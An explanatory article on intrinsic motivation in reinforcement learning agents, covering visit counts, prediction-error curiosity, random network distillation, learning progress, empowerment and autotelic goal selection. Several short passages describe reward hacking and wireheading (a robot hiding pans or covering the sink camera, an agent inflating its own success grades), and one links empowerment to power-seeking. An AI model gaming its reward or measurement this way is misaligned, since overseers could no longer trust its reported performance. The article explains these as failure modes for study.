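# Intrinsic motivation and self-evaluation in artificial agents: whether autonomy needs them, and what could go wrong

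## What intrinsic motivation, self-evaluation and autonomy mean

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a way of designing agents to explore or practise without a reward for any particular task. Such an agent scores its own experience, for instance by how new an observation is or how fast a skill is improving, and learns to act in ways that raise the score. Self-evaluation is an agent's broader ability to estimate how well it is doing. Some researchers hold that a machine cannot be autonomous without a motivation of its own. Others worry about what a machine might do once its objectives, or its standard of success, come from inside it.

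### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them, over and over. Its policy is the rule, learned or programmed, by which it picks its next action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its policy so that more reward arrives. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the standard objective as the expected discounted reward:

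$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows the policy.

Suppose a household robot starts work in a kitchen it has never seen and earns a reward of 1 for fetching a mug. It knows of one mug, in the dishwasher, ten steps away. With γ at 0.9, going there is worth 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. Next to the robot is a closed cupboard. If the cupboard holds mugs, the robot will have one in three steps, which is worth 0.73. If it holds only plates, the whole trip takes twelve steps, which is worth 0.28. A robot that needs only one mug should look in the cupboard if the chance of finding mugs there is above roughly 15%. A robot that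 will fetch mugs every day should look even if the chance is lower, since it can use what it learns again tomorrow. This is the choice between exploring and exploiting, where exploiting means relying on what the agent already knows.

A robot new to the kitchen does not know the odds of finding a mug by each route. If it has never found one, everything it has tried has earned zero reward, so it cannot use reward to choose between policies. Belikov notes that reinforcement learning is highly effective when the reward is dense, meaning that it arrives often. Intrinsic reward is one proposal for cases where reward is infrequent.

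### From monkeys to machines

Psychologists developed the idea of intrinsic motivation because their leading theory of motivation could not explain play. That theory, associated with Clark Hull, held that animals work to reduce physiological imbalances such as hunger. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues described rhesus monkeys that worked at mechanical puzzles for long periods without any food reward, and proposed a "manipulation drive" to explain it. This was the first use of the term "intrinsic motivation", according to *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014). In later experiments, monkeys learned to perform actions that let them look through a window at other monkeys, and mice learned to perform actions that produced only a click or a movement of the cage platform.

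Early explanations of intrinsic motivation focused on whether a stimulus was complex, new or surprising. In 1959 Robert White turned to the animal's own actions and argued that animals seek "effectance", the competence to change their environment at will. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci later tied this to people setting their own goals. Their 2000 definition of intrinsic motivation, which *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) quotes as a common one, is doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence".

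Nobody can program that definition into a robot as it stands. It relies on notions such as fun and challenge, and *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* points out that psychologists do not agree on what those are. Roboticists and computer scientists therefore left out the satisfaction and kept the function that intrinsic motivation appears to serve in animals, which is to build up knowledge and skill that may be useful later. Jürgen Schmidhuber published an early computational version in 1991. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) asked whether a machine could have a drive towards novel situations like the one seen in children, and proposed a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity.

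In this literature, "intrinsic" refers to the source of a reward. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if the agent computes it only from what it observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* adds that the calculation must not depend on prior knowledge of the particular tasks the agent will meet. An extrinsic reward is a score for success at a task that someone outside the agent has set. Neither condition for intrinsic reward implies that the agent enjoys what it does. The curious robot in the kitchen raises a number when it opens a new cupboard, just as the mug-fetching robot does when it delivers a mug.

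The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is less clear than the definitions suggest. A low-battery signal also arises inside a robot, yet recharging resembles eating, which psychologists class as extrinsically motivated because it secures a valuable outcome. In animals, every reward signal arises inside the brain, including the one for food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis considered evolution and concluded that no sharp feature separates the two kinds of reward. They instead propose a continuum based on how directly a reward relates to evolutionary success, with food near one end and play far from it.

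*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) raises a different complaint, calling the machine version of intrinsic motivation "approximate, synthetic" because the designer merely adds an incentive to look in unfamiliar places. In theories of creativity, intrinsic motivation is an interest in the task itself, which may extend to choosing another task or reframing this one to make it more enjoyable. The complaint is fair as a description. In a typical curiosity system, the agent computes the reward using a formula that a person wrote, which matters a good deal when considering the agent's autonomy.

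### Four kinds of self-evaluation

"The agent evaluates itself" can refer to at least four different estimates. The kitchen robot could make all of them in one morning.

| What the agent estimates | In the kitchen | What would show the estimate to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward | Looking in the closed cupboard is worth about 0.6 | The rewards that actually follow, averaged over many tries |
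| Learning progress | The failure rate with drawers has fallen from 60% to 40% over the last fifty attempts | A longer record, or a separate test with new drawers |
| Confidence in an answer | The white jar holds sugar, with 90% probability | A taste; over many such answers, nine in ten should be right |
| A grade for finished work | The table, now laid, deserves 8 out of 10 | The judgement of the person who wanted it laid |

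Many ordinary reinforcement learning systems estimate future reward but have no built-in curiosity. If estimating reward counts as self-evaluation, then self-evaluation is already common, and the claim that autonomy requires it is rather weak.

Learning progress is the estimate most closely tied to intrinsic motivation. It is the rate at which prediction error or failure on some activity is falling, and a designer can use it directly as a reward. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes models in which an agent estimates its probability of achieving a goal. In some models, motivation is high when that probability is low, and in others it is high while the probability is rising. A robot that cannot open a locked drawer would stay motivated to try under the first rule but not under the second. Baldassarre and colleagues also report that when Santucci and others compared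 signals for deciding which skill to practise, measures of improving competence did better than measures based on errors in predicting what an action would do.

Confidence is a judgement about how likely one is to be wrong. Belikov treats the ability to make this judgement as part of metacognition, the capacity to model one's own understanding. He ranks it among the more advanced forms of learning in animals, though he calls the ranking a heuristic. An agent can perform badly and still have accurate confidence, as when a robot puts its chance of opening a drawer at 30% and succeeds 30% of the time.

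Unlike confidence in a plain fact, a grade for finished work depends on a standard. The robot may see exactly where each fork is and still give a high grade to a table laid in a way the household dislikes. More inspection will not help, because the error is in the standard. If nobody else checks the table, the robot's grade is the only measure of success.

That can lead to the failures that worry safety researchers. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend, as when a robot rewarded for an empty sink hides the dirty pans in the oven. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement of reward itself, as when the robot covers the camera that monitors the sink. Alignment is the effort to keep AI systems' behaviour and goals in line with human values. When an agent computes its own reward or grades its own work, the measurement happens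 inside the agent, so its designer has to consider whether it can tamper with that measurement or drift towards whatever happens to score well.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers tend to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) first rule out systems that are merely automated, such as a driverless underground train, which responds to different inputs but always by fixed rules, and neither learns nor has goals of its own.

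At the lowest level of autonomy proper, a system finds its own way to reach a goal that someone else has set. For example, a robot told to make tea works out how to do it. One level up, the system also generates sub-goals. The robot decides to learn where the mugs are and to practise opening drawers because both will help it make tea. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Making tea remains the final goal, pursued for its own sake, and someone else still sets it. A designer also supplied the heuristics that the robot uses to choose its sub-goals. Van Lier and colleagues still consider this a real change, because a sufficiently general heuristic does not determine which goals the system will set itself.

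The level above this is open-ended learning, in which a system keeps acquiring new skills without a fixed final task. The robot is now told, roughly, to learn as much as possible about living in a kitchen. Rewards for novelty, surprise or improving competence can drive it to discover goals and practise them. The paper describes this much autonomy as remote from what applied robotics requires, since customers buy robots for a purpose. According to the paper, the techniques should still be useful where the task is underspecified or the surroundings keep changing, but it warns that nobody can then fully anticipate what the system will learn.

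The top level of the ladder is setting final goals, which is where popular discussion of autonomous machines tends to begin. The paper sets this level aside in a footnote, as a mark of "human or full autonomy". An open-ended learner has great freedom in what it practises, but a designer still gave it its overriding instruction, to learn. Intrinsic motivation also has a modest place on the ladder. The two lower levels do without it, and at the level of open-ended learning van Lier and colleagues present it as only one instance of the approach.

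Some computer scientists don't treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, distinguish two meanings of the word. One is independence: the less an agent needs others to reach its goals, the more autonomous it is. The other, which they prefer, is the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. A robot that needs a person's help to reach the top shelf is less independent, but it is still autonomous in their sense if it generated the goal of seeing what is up there. Such goals come from what they call a motivation, a lasting preference that doesn't derive from any further goal. In their example, greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

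### Giving oneself the law

Philosophers usually require more than this for autonomy. The word's Greek roots mean "self" and "law", and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* quotes Kant's formula that autonomy is "the property that the will has of being a law to itself". This law is the moral law, and on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), it must not take any content from sense or desire. Since curiosity is a desire, a creature that simply follows its curiosity is not autonomous in Kant's sense, however inventive the results. Giving a robot an intrinsic reward therefore brings it no closer to this kind of autonomy.

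Most later accounts are less demanding. They require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense the person's own. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, a desire is authentic if the person also has a second-order desire to be moved to act by it. Critics reply that manipulation can shape second-order desires as easily as first-order ones, so a third order would be needed to authenticate the second, and so on without end. Some philosophers therefore look at how the person's desires came about.

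An open-ended learning robot might partly achieve competence, but authenticity is harder. The robot's curiosity came from a designer, which does not by itself rule out authenticity, since people did not choose their curiosity either. More importantly, the four kinds of self-evaluation all measure performance against some standard, while Frankfurt's condition concerns the agent's attitude to that standard. A robot could therefore track its own learning progress very well without ever considering whether that progress is worth having.

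### What "needed" can mean

The claim that autonomy needs intrinsic motivation may be about learning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) describe reusable skills as "needed for competent autonomy" and offer intrinsically motivated learning as a way for agents to acquire them. On this reading, agents without an intrinsic reward will fail to learn hard tasks or will learn them much too slowly. Experiments can test this by training otherwise identical agents with and without the intrinsic reward. They also need to test agents given human demonstrations or a denser task reward, because Chentanez and colleagues call only the skills necessary, and an agent might acquire them in these other ways.

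The sentence may instead be about choosing what to do. An agent with no assigned task has to find its own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes one solution, the autotelic agent, which invents, selects and practises its own goals and finds it rewarding to get closer to them. It also describes a rival solution, in which the system asks a large language model to propose new and interesting problems, on the assumption that the model has learned from human writing what is interesting. If that works, an agent can choose its tasks without any drive of its own. The two camps disagree about whether what the model has learned will still be a good guide once the agent is far from anything people have written about.

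The claim that autonomy needs motivation can also be read as a definition. In *Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define agents as objects with goals and autonomous agents as agents with motivations, so an agent without motivations is by definition not autonomous. Their later work with Munroe adds that if every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate goals themselves. That argument is sound, but the agent that starts the chain can be a person rather than a machine. Suppose a robot fetches mugs all day on someone else's orders but finds its own way to do it. For van Lier and colleagues, it already has some autonomy. For Luck and colleagues, it has none unless it also has motivations from which it generates goals. The two groups could agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether it is autonomous, so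 no experiment could settle the question.

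## How an agent can compute its own reward or choose its own goals

Most agents with an intrinsic reward also have a task, so their designer has to turn two rewards into one number. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), a comparison of such agents on Atari video games, gives the usual form:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta \cdot i_t$$

Here e<sub>t</sub> is the extrinsic reward at step t, i<sub>t</sub> is the intrinsic reward that the agent computes, and β is a positive number that scales i<sub>t</sub>. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise r<sub>t</sub> like any other reward.

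β works as an exchange rate between curiosity and the task. Suppose the kitchen robot earns 1 for every mug it fetches, and its intrinsic reward for opening a cupboard is 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has opened that cupboard. A hundred openings of the same cupboard add up to 18.6 units of intrinsic reward. With β at 0.05 they are worth 0.93, slightly less than one mug. With β at 1 they are worth more than eighteen mugs, and the robot may do better by playing with the cupboard door than by working.

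Researchers often set β by trial or guesswork. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used 0.05 after a coarse search. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) multiplied the intrinsic reward by 0.01 without tuning and left finding the best combination to future work. A fixed β is also hard to set because the intrinsic reward shrinks as the world becomes familiar. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its long-run totals vary.

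In games, a standard agent counts no reward after "game over", which would make a curious agent too cautious. A player who tries a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room risks only having to start again, but the standard calculation treats a failed jump as the loss of all future discoveries. Burda and colleagues' agent therefore counts intrinsic reward from future games, but counts task reward only until the current game ends. If it counted task reward from future games too, it could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent estimates the two kinds of future reward separately and adds the estimates.

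### Counting visits

Suppose the kitchen robot has no mugs to fetch and sits in a room with two displays. Each time it looks, a clock shows the next digit, returning to 0 after 9, and a screen shows a random digit from 0 to 9. The robot can learn to predict the clock perfectly, but nothing it learns will help it predict the screen.

The simplest intrinsic reward counts visits. If N(x) is the number of times the agent has been in state x, the bonus is

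$$\beta \, i(x) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x)}}$$

The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. In the room, the ten digits on each display come up about equally often, so the bonuses for the clock and the screen shrink at the same rate. The robot therefore gets no more reward for studying the clock than for watching the screen, but it doesn't get stuck at the screen.

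Counting fails in large worlds. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so N is nearly always zero and everything looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any image on the basis of the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of image x just before the agent sees it and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were merely counting, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N+1)/(n+1), where n is the total number of images. Solving those two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

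$$\hat{N}(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\big(1-\rho'(x)\big)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

If one more look at a cupboard raises the probability the model assigns to that image from 0.04 to 0.0495, the pseudo-count is 4. If the probability rises only to 0.0401, the pseudo-count is about 384, because a model that hardly changes must already have been trained on many similar images. Similar images therefore share their counts. The researchers tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, although the cars were in different places each time. It remained well below the true number of crossings.

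The method requires that seeing an image never lower the probability the density model assigns to it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory also requires the model's learning to slow down over time. If the model kept learning at full speed, ρ′ would stay well above ρ, and the agent would keep earning a bonus for things it had seen thousands of times. Randomness can also keep the bonus from fading. If the screen showed television static instead of ten digits, no picture would ever recur, and the bonus would fade only if the density model came to treat all static as alike.

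### Prediction error and the noisy TV

An agent can also reward itself for being wrong about what happens next. It trains a world model to predict the next observation from the current one and its own action, and the reward is the size of the error:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here x<sub>t+1</sub> is what the agent observes and x̂<sub>t+1</sub> is what the model predicted. Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first agent of this kind to 1990. The agent is meant to seek out situations its model predicts badly. As the model improves there, the reward should fall toward zero and the agent should move on.

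The robot in the room begins by guessing 4.5, the average digit, for both displays. It can never do better on the screen, where the squared distance from 4.5 to a digit is equally likely to be 0.25, 2.25, 6.25, 12.25 or 20.25, for an average of 8.25. Suppose the average error on the clock falls to zero over sixty looks.

| Looks at each display | Clock: squared error | Screen: squared error | Clock: fall since the row above | Screen: fall since the row above |
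|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | 8.25 | | |
| 20 | 4.00 | 8.25 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 8.25 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 8.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 8.25 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the error itself, the robot gets a reward of 8.25 each time it looks at the screen, indefinitely, while the reward for looking at the clock shrinks as the robot learns to predict the clock. The robot therefore ends up staring at the screen. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a curious agent in front of a television showing static. Schmidhuber (1991) warned in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that an agent rewarded for error would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

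An agent rewarded for surprise still earns reward from random events when its world model is perfect. Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that if surprise is measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, the average reward under a perfect model equals the event's entropy, which is its built-in randomness. An event that isn't random can have the same effect if the model is too weak to predict it or a sensor misses the relevant cause. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the wall and the robot's own body, so the robot may keep crashing, which makes the flaw in the reward a safety hazard as well.

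### Changing what the agent predicts

One solution is to stop the agent from predicting irrelevant things. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they neither affect it nor respond to it.

Their agent therefore learns a compressed description of each image, φ(s). Its inverse model receives the descriptions of two successive images and has to guess which action the agent took between them. Training on this puzzle shapes φ to keep the details that reveal the agent's actions, and gives it no reason to keep the rest. A forward model then predicts the next description from the current one and the action, and its error is the reward:

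$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where η is a scaling factor. The random digits on the screen are of no use in guessing how the robot moved, so φ can leave them out, and the screen stops paying. Unfortunately the same is true of the clock, which the robot doesn't control either. The filter that frees the robot from the screen may also blind it to the one thing in the room worth learning. The large-scale study recognises this drawback: the learned description may omit important parts of the world that the agent cannot immediately affect.

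The filter also fails if the agent controls the randomness. If the robot has a remote control that puts a new random digit on the screen, a change of digit is good evidence that the robot pressed the button. Training therefore favors a φ that includes the digit, and the prediction error returns. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze, the agents learned the route to the goal far more slowly.

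Random network distillation changes the question altogether. Instead of predicting the next observation, the agent predicts the output of a fixed neural network on the observation it has just received:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The target network f has fixed random weights, and the predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to imitate it. The target's outputs are arbitrary, but f always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor becomes accurate on familiar images. The predictor's error stays high on unfamiliar images, which makes it a rough measure of novelty.

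Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available fit. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. Using a fixed target of suitable size removes the errors caused by randomness and an inadequate model, though training can still go wrong. In the room, the screen shows only ten pictures. Once the predictor has learned the target's output for each, the reward disappears, even though the robot still cannot predict which digit will come next.

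If the predictor learned to copy the target network perfectly, new images would earn no reward. To test whether this might happen, the researchers trained predictors on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The error on new examples of that digit was high when it had been rare in training and fell as it became more common, so the predictor had not simply copied the target. A screen of static is a harder case because every picture is new, and the reward fades only to the extent that training on old static reduces the error on new static. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses another weakness, inconsistency in the bonus, by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution. This makes it possible to analyse how the reward converges, but the analysis assumes that different states have independent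 distributions, which, according to the paper, may not hold for similar states.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

The other response to the noisy TV is to reward learning rather than error. Information gain does so by measuring how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world and gives each model m a weight w<sub>t</sub>(m), its current probability. After an observation it updates the weights, and the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

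$$i_t = \sum_m w_{t+1}(m)\,\log_2\frac{w_{t+1}(m)}{w_t(m)}$$

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the clock running forwards and backwards. One tick shows which is true, so the robot gains log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.5), or 1 bit, of information. The next tick adds none. If the robot is already certain that the screen is random, each new digit still carries log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 3.3 bits, of surprise, but it changes no belief and so earns no reward.

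Bellemare and colleagues note that information gain is often impractical or impossible to compute for a complex model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, it is never more than 1/N̂, one over the pseudo-count. After a hundred visits, that limits the reward to 0.01, while the square-root bonus would still be 0.1 before scaling by β. Kolter and Ng had already shown that no bonus capped at β/N can guarantee near-optimal learning. In theory, then, an agent driven by information gain can stop exploring too soon.

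Learning progress takes less computation to measure, because the agent needs only a record of its own errors, not probabilities over possible worlds. Schmidhuber's 1991 system trained a second module to estimate how unreliable the world model's predictions were, and rewarded the agent for the improvement in that estimate after each step of learning. It rewarded a change in confidence, whereas some recent methods for training language models reward the level of confidence.

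Oudeyer and colleagues objected that a comparison just before and just after a single experience is too sensitive to chance. On the screen, for example, the squared error can drop from 20.25 to 0.25 between two looks though the robot has learned nothing. Their robot uses averages instead:

$$LP_t = \bar{e}_{t-\tau} - \bar{e}_t$$

Here ē<sub>t</sub> is the average error over roughly the last 25 experiences, and τ is typically 15, so the robot compares its recent average with the average from 15 experiences earlier. The reward is positive when errors are falling and negative when they are rising.

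The last two columns of the table show progress of this kind, measured over steps of 20 looks. The clock gives reward while the robot is learning it, and the screen gives none on average, so the robot attends to the clock. Once it has mastered the clock, neither display gives reward, and the robot can look for something else to learn. Measured progress on the screen still varies by chance, by about 1.5 in either direction with the averages above, but these variations cancel out over time.

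This works only if the robot compares errors from similar activities. If it kept a single list of errors for everything it did, turning from the screen to the mastered clock would reduce its error from 8.25 to 0, which would look like rapid learning. Oudeyer and colleagues observe that a robot rewarded in this way will fixate on sudden switches between activities instead of getting better at any of them. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, starts by treating all experience as one region. When a region holds too many experiences, the system splits it in two so that outcomes within each part vary as little as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors, and the robot chooses the action it expects to lead to the fastest progress.

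Learning progress is still hard to compute at scale. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, and used learned features instead. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, describes it as an approximation to optimal exploration that takes little computation and has been proven optimal under specific assumptions, but finds no single agreed way to calculate it. Learning progress also gives no reward for early attempts that show no measurable improvement. If a robot needs two hundred failures at a lock before its first success, and the failures all look the same, it makes no measurable progress during those attempts and will probably give up.

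### Empowerment

Empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it has learned. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted a measure of how good a situation is that would suit any animal or robot. They drew on the board game Othello, where players improved once they understood the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

A plain count of actions isn't enough, since several actions may have the same result. The researchers instead treat the agent's actions as messages to its own future sensors, and ask how much information could get through:

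$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I\big(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n}\big)$$

A<sub>t</sub><sup>n</sup> is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S<sub>t+n</sub> is the sensor reading at the end of it. I is mutual information, the number of bits the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might distribute its choices among the possible sequences.

In a deterministic world, where an action always has the same result in the same situation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach 16 states from a hallway has an empowerment of 4 bits, which falls to 1 bit in a dead end where it can reach only 2. On an open grid where the robot can stand still or move one square in any of four directions, it has 625 possible sequences of four actions. Those sequences end on only 41 different squares,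 so its four-step empowerment is about 5.4 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment measures both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. If a robot's only sensor is a camera and the lights go out, its empowerment drops to zero, even if it can still move freely.

An agent that maximises empowerment is not drawn to randomness. The robot cannot influence the digits on the screen, so they add nothing to its empowerment. But if the screen has a keypad that lets the robot choose which digit appears, the keypad alone gives it about 3.3 bits of empowerment, even after a thousand presses. The measure depends on the number of steps n, which the designer chooses, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with n. Maximising empowerment also gives an agent a reason to keep its options but no reason to use them, which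 is why the measure comes up in arguments about power-seeking.

### Agents that choose their own goals

An autotelic agent chooses a goal, such as "drawer open", and checks whether it has succeeded. A curious robot may open a drawer because drawers are interesting at the moment, without having that goal or checking for success. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the word "autotelic" to the Greek for "self" and "goal", and later work credits Colas and colleagues (2022) with its current use. Such an agent repeats five steps.

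1. It represents goals in a form it can work with, such as a target sensor reading or a sentence like "the top drawer is open". Each goal g comes with a reward function R<sub>g</sub>, which tests whether the agent has reached it.
2. It generates a goal, for instance by recalling a state it once saw or by combining words it knows.
3. It selects a goal to practise, favouring those on which it estimates that it is making progress.
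4. It practises with a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which picks an action a on the basis of both the current state s and the goal g.
5. It judges whether it succeeded, using R<sub>g</sub>, and records the result.

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an agent with a probability distribution from which it draws goals, a goal-conditioned policy and a reward function. The policy can learn by much the same algorithms as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent supplies its own goals.

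Suppose that over its last fifty attempts at each goal, the kitchen robot's success rate has risen from 40% to 60% at opening drawers and from 10% to 15% at pouring water. It has stayed at 98% for fetching mugs and at zero for opening a locked door. If the robot selects goals in proportion to progress, it will spend 80% of its practice on drawers, 20% on pouring and none on the other two. It also needs to choose a goal at random occasionally, or it would never discover that someone had unlocked the door. As drawers become easy, the robot spends less time on them and more on other goals. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, call this a self-curriculum, which moves from easier to harder goals until the agent has mastered all the skills it can achieve. They consider the representation of goals paramount. For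 example, a robot that can only describe positions of its gripper will never set itself the goal of making tea.

The robot grades its own attempts and learns from those grades when it practises, because it has no other reward. It also uses the grades to choose its next goal, since it computes its progress from its record of successes. Suppose R<sub>g</sub> counts a drawer as open whenever the handle has moved. The robot learns that rattling the handle is enough to count as success, its recorded success rate climbs from 40% to 90%, and this apparent progress leads it to practise rattling even more. If the robot had an outside task, such as fetching mugs, the mistake would at least make it fetch fewer of them. Without an outside measure of performance, the mistake can persist until a person looks at the drawers.

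### Language models that propose goals or predict progress

Learning progress alone is a poor guide when there are endless things to learn. The robot could make real progress at placing a mug one centimetre from the edge of the table, then two, then three, without learning anything useful. *OMNI* (2023) identifies the lack of a formula for picking out tasks that are interesting as well as learnable as a central difficulty for open-ended learning. It uses a foundation model, a large model trained on great quantities of human-made data, to judge which tasks are interesting, so that a fourth variation on placing the mug can be discarded.

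*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has the model invent the tasks and write the code for the simulated worlds in which an agent will practise them. The model cannot take in the whole archive of earlier tasks, so it sees only a small batch of related ones before proposing each new task. The system then retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the proposal, and a model judges in a separate query whether the proposal is interesting enough to keep. The paper compares this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. The check relies on the claim that models are often better at recognising a good solution than at producing one, which matters for self-evaluation in general.

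*MAGELLAN* (2025) instead uses a language model to help select goals. An agent that describes its goals in words may have too many to track its success on each one separately. Earlier methods either struggled with large sets of goals or relied on experts to sort the goals into categories. *MAGELLAN* estimates the agent's learning progress with the language model that already drives the agent, and learns how goals relate in meaning. If a robot is getting better at "open the top drawer", its estimated progress on "open the middle drawer" can rise before it has tried that goal. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity uses regions to address the same problem of deciding which experiences belong together.

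The two uses of a language model differ in how much of the motivation comes from the agent itself. *OMNI*'s judgement of what is interesting is not intrinsic on the strict definition, because it comes from human data rather than the agent's own experience. *MAGELLAN*'estimate is closer to intrinsic because it concerns the agent's own competence, but the language model's prior knowledge still affects which goals *MAGELLAN* treats as similar.

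## Theory: does an autonomous agent need a drive of its own?

Suppose a robot has to pass through ten doors in a row. Each door has two buttons, one that opens it and one that sends the robot back to the start. The correct buttons never change, and the only reward is behind the tenth door.

A robot that learns only from this reward has nothing to learn from until its first success. If it presses at random, the chance of ten correct presses in a row is 1/2<sup>10</sup>, so it needs 1,024 attempts on average.

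If the robot gets an intrinsic reward for reaching doors it has not seen, it repeats the presses that have taken it farthest, then tries a button at the newest door. If that button is wrong, it presses the other one next time. It fails at most once per door, so it needs at most 11 attempts, and 6 on average. With twenty doors, random pressing takes over a million attempts on average, while the novelty-seeking robot needs at most 21.

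This is the simplest theoretical case for giving an autonomous learner a drive of its own. But the example suits novelty unusually well, because every unseen door is on the way to the reward. If the wrong buttons opened onto a thousand empty rooms, the same robot would spend its time exploring them. Much of the robot's advantage also comes from remembering which buttons have failed. A robot with no intrinsic reward that worked through a list of untried buttons would also need at most 11 attempts. The example is a good argument against exploring at random, but intrinsic reward is only one of the alternatives.

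### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

The case for a separate drive would be stronger if the best reward for a learner were often something other than success at its task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a search problem. The designer has a fitness measure F, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments E in which the agent might live. The agent learns from a reward function r, which need not match F. Its life in one environment produces a history h. The optimal reward is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

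$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and 𝓡<sub>A</sub> is the set of reward functions it could use. The best reward function therefore depends on both the agent's learning algorithm and its environment.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal that lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal's fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function penalized the animal 0.05 for each step it was hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. But if that penalty was too large, the animal spent too much time drinking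 and ate too seldom.

Given unlimited time, the animal would have learned that drinking makes eating possible, since its learning algorithm converges on the best policy for whatever reward it has. But each animal lived for only 75,000 steps and had to learn where the food and water were, so the penalty for thirst helped it learn to drink sooner.

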